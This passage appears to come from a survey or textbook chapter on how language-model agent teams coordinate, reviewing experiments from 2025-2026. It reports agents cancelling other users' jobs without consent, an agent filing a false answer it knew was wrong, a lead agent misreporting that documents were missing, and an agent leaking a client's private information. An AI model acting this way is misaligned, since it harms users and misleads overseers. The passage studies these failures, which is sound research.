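The learners in the earlier sections change their behaviour in small steps over many rounds. A language-model agent (a language model that can use tools such as a file editor or messaging system) often gets only one attempt at a task. Its network usually stays fixed while it works, so it doesn't follow a payoff gradient towards an equilibrium.

Language-model agents may not need to learn to coordinate by trial and error. Two of them can read the payoff table of the two-option game, see that both choosing A gives the highest payoff, and choose A in the first round. They may already share conventions because their training data overlap, and they can often talk to each other. Engineers also tend to build teams from copies of one model, and each copy can predict its partners by working out what it would do in their place. In the lever game, for example,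 copies that all favour the first of the nine equally good levers match every time.

The convergence theorems and lower bounds therefore don't directly apply to these agents. Researchers have mostly measured how good the group's outcome is, which is the fourth meaning of "harder".

### Copies that cannot talk

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two copies of a model can coordinate in a single round without communicating. They told each copy that its counterpart ran the same model, showed it a payoff table with two to ten actions per player, and asked it to assign a probability to each action. They tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which run on their developers' servers, and eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

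A pair scores 1 if it earns the highest joint payoff in the table and −1 if it earns the lowest. It scores 0 if it does as well as the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. This baseline is low. In the two-option game, it is the mixed equilibrium's payoff of 2/3, so a pair that settled on B would score 0.25 even though it would earn only half of what it could.

The two hosted models did well. Gemini's average score was between 0.77 and 1.00 at every table size, while the smallest model's was between 0.15 and 0.20. These averages cover seven types of game, but the players' interests clearly coincide in only two. In coordination games both players gain by choosing the same action, and in anti-coordination games both gain by choosing different ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both. Several smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored above zero in coordination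 games but below −0.5 in anti-coordination games.

If the two robots that must use different doors each toss a fair coin, they succeed half the time and score 0 on this measure. If both reason their way to the same door, they always fail and score −1. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the low scores to identical reasoning, which helps when agents must match and hurts when they must differ.

The hosted models' success needs another explanation, because two robots that choose with the same probabilities can never beat the coin toss. The copies may have used their labels, Player 1 and Player 2, to take different roles, much as an identifying number lets copies of one network act differently.

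Larger groups did worse. In games with four to six agents in two teams, the best score in coordination games was 0.13 with two actions, and eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below zero. With three actions, the score of one of the two leading models fell from 0.13 to −0.12. Sinishaw and colleagues left the hosted models out of these games because of cost, so the result doesn't cover the strongest models.

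The experiment also does not compare common-interest games with zero-sum ones. It used matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors only as controls, because the joint payoff in a zero-sum game is always the same and so cannot be used to score the agents.

### Crowding onto one server

Agents also have difficulty acting differently in a more practical setting. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one computing job each and let them choose between two servers in every round. After server A recovered, a status report still listed it as unavailable.

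In one test, nine jobs remained in the last round, when server A could process six and server B could process two. The agents knew that A might recover, and each saw a record of a successful request to A. In all 24 trials with Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose A, so only six jobs finished, although the two servers together could have completed eight.

Selfishness doesn't explain this outcome, even though each agent cared only about its own job. If the other eight choose A, an agent has a two in three chance of success by choosing A but is certain to succeed by choosing B. If every agent had chosen A with probability 3/4 and B otherwise, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

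Small differences between the agents were enough to spread them across the servers. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without telling it what to do with the number. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents completed more jobs when their members received different numbers than when everyone received the same one, although the overall share of agents choosing each server barely changed.

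Shared information can also make copies of a model switch back and forth between options. In a version where both servers worked throughout, all 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna first chose A. The ten whose requests failed then all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. The two players with two bins behave similarly when they start with identical strategies and take steps that are too large. When Ezaki and colleagues hid the counts of recent requests, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

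People may differ enough to avoid some of this crowding. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a route-choice experiment in which people and agents received the same warning about other drivers. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes per journey, but no agent did. Copies don't always crowd together, however. One model's agents stayed close to an even split between the roads when they received a tip without the warning.

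### When effort has a private cost

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models on the weakest-link game, among others. Ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each player's payoff is

2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort).

If all choose 10, each earns 10. A player who drops to 9 alone earns 2 × 9 − 9 = 9, so nobody gains by choosing less. But every other common level is also an equilibrium, including 0. The game resembles the two-option game with more options, except that players' payoffs can differ. If one player chooses 0 and the rest choose 10, that player earns nothing and the others lose 10 each.

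The private cost of effort changes which outcome the learning rule favours. The game is a potential game whose potential is twice the lowest effort minus the sum of all ten efforts. When everyone chooses effort e, the potential is 2e − 10e = −8e, which is highest at zero. Log-linear learning, the rule with occasional mistakes that finds the best outcome in common-interest games, would therefore favour zero effort. If the players instead split the cost of effort equally, they would all receive the same payoff, and the rule would favour effort 10.

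The models played close to the best outcome 64% of the time, far more often than in games with a stronger temptation to free-ride, where the figure was as low as 0.5%. In experiments with people, groups usually drift down to an effort of 3 or 4. However, the models were told in their instructions that the best outcome for everyone was for all players to choose 10, so they needed to trust the other players but didn't need to discover the best outcome themselves.

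Kumar and colleagues also had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports. For each standard deviation increase in a model's weakest-link effort, its teams' reports scored about 2 points higher for accuracy on a 100-point scale, but about 4 points lower for quality and about 10 points lower for completeness. These are correlations across only 41 models, and they give little reason to choose a model for a team based on this game alone.

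### Coordination failure and conflict of interest

A group can do badly because its members fail to coordinate or because their interests conflict. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the group would still do badly if every agent received the group's total payoff.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns 0. The models consistently defected when they played once. If each player instead received the sum of both payoffs, two cooperators would get 4 each, a mixed pair 3 each and two defectors 2 each, so cooperating would always be better and the conflict would disappear. This change would not help two agents stuck on B in the two-option game, because it would only double every payoff in their table.

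Talking also affects the two cases differently. If one of the agents at B announces that it will choose A, and its partner believes it, both then do best by choosing A. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives neither player a reason to cooperate.

Changing the incentives can help there. Suppose the players sign a contract that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. The defector now ends up with 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Contracts like this, and mediators that players could let decide for them, were the most effective remedies in the experiments.

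### A shared goal that nobody checks

Failures can persist even when the agents share a goal and can communicate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents were copies of the same Claude model.

In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to give up one target or compromise on both.

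With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

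The teams' sepsis programs scored lower on safety but also saved money, so the lower score isn't simply a lower payoff. The experiment shows that a team balances safety and savings differently from a single copy with the same instructions, and Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's balance as the standard.

The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of individuals to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview agents did all three less often in teams. Coders tended to finish their own module and leave the rest alone, even when they saw a harmful result.

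The researchers then tried several changes to the team. The table shows how much each change raised the safety score over the unmodified team's, averaged over five models. It also includes the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Gain on sepsis task (points) | Share of that gain linked to testing, noticing and fixing | Gain on news task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
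| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety document and lead | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a set of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document had little effect on how often agents tested or fixed the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that it made each coder more cautious instead. Using both was the most reliable remedy, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

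Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The group chat's effect depended on the model. On the sepsis task, the chat raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview and lowered it by 3 with Opus 4.6.

The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangements caused the total gains. The shares in the third column are weaker evidence, because the agents determined whether they tested or fixed anything. On the news task, testing, noticing and fixing explained at most about a quarter of the larger gains, and none of these effects was statistically significant.

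Any one of the eight coders could have run the finished program and repaired it, but each treated its own module as its whole job. That may be why giving one agent a wider job was often enough to fix the problem. This failure differs from being stuck at a poor equilibrium such as B, where two players can improve only by moving together.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that don't start with a shared goal. Each user has a separate agent, and the agents draw on one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The paper compares these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that receives every user's requests.

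In the computing task, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their budget allowed. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible total value when they could message each other and 7% when they could not, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing in large groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen.

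A shared objective might reduce this harm. When the researchers added a leader told to maximize total value and rank jobs accordingly, the teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. In a related task, where agents had to merge code before a deadline, ordinary Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value. Teams that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a leader as with one, and a team with a leader reached 97%. The agents' difficulty apparently came more from lacking a common ranking than from being unable to follow one.

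The comparison with the coordinator doesn't isolate the effect of separate goals, however, because the coordinator also has all the information in one place. Some of the failures would happen even if the agents shared a goal. In a third task, agents arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had made a special request. The agent that placed the final order was almost always sent the request, but the message reached its working context in time in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

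More communication didn't always help either. In the clinic task, Opus 5 teams without direct messages booked urgent patients successfully 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that had them. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes.

A higher total score may not satisfy every user. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with this interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent whose goal was the total would have reason to do the same, so users' interests can still conflict even when a shared objective removes the conflict between their agents.

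### What surveys of failures add

Surveys of recorded runs can reveal failures that experiments were not designed to test. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) examined 1,642 runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. A language model applied these labels after the researchers had validated its judgements.

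Some teams improved after a redesign that kept the same model, which suggests that their failures were partly due to how they were organised. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rates measured with them may no longer hold.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and kept its own files. The researchers tagged events automatically, read the runs to develop categories, and checked important labels against records of what each agent had done. They identified 20 kinds of failure.

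Their survey helps separate coordination from conflict because it covers both. Of its 488 scenarios, 374 were cooperative, 56 mixed-motive and 58 competitive. In a cooperative legal task, the lead agent reported that documents had not been provided, although another agent held them and the lead had never asked. Leads usually contacted their peers when the instructions named who held the missing documents but often failed to do so otherwise, even though nobody gained from these omissions. In a mixed-motive security task, by contrast, an agent had private instructions to hide which computer an attacker had used. It received proof of the true answer but filed a false one. Better communication would not have corrected this, because the agent already had the evidence.

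Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case, in any kind of scenario, in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source on its own initiative. One member's mistake can therefore spread through a team even when all its members want the right answer.

The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the survey shows which ones occur but not how common they are in ordinary use. Without a single-agent comparison, it also can't show how many of the failures come from working in a team.

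### Building and overseeing teams

Giving agents the same goal doesn't ensure a good joint outcome. For language models, the evidence for this is a set of experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, which used only Claude models. The theory of simple learners suggests the same conclusion, but it applies only by analogy to working teams of language models, so it doesn't show that they get stuck at poor equilibria. The failures in these teams look more like agents missing information and no agent taking responsibility for a task.

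The case for giving copies different roles is stronger, because the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues agrees with the theory of identical strategies. Experiments also support making one agent responsible for the whole result, but that agent needs suitable powers and instructions. In the group-booking task, letting only a leader check out worked no better than running the task again, while a software rule that forced the agent to read its messages did work.

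Overseers should test agents together as a team. On one of Srinivasan and colleagues' two software tasks, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single-agent performance, and on the other it had the smallest, so neither testing the model alone nor testing a team on one task predicted the result on the other. Overseers should also check more than the team's score. In one contract dispute studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues, the settlement passed all ten checks even though one agent had revealed information that its client wanted to keep private.

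The case for testing language-model teams with unfamiliar members rests mainly on analogy. Teams built from one model could depend on shared habits, as the self-play agents in Hanabi did. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation between models in repeated social dilemmas fell sharply when their partners varied, but those games involve conflicting interests. Srinivasan and colleagues used a single model for each team, so did not test mixed teams. A direct test would replace one or two of the coders with another developer's model, keep the goal and instructions the same, and measure how much the result changed.
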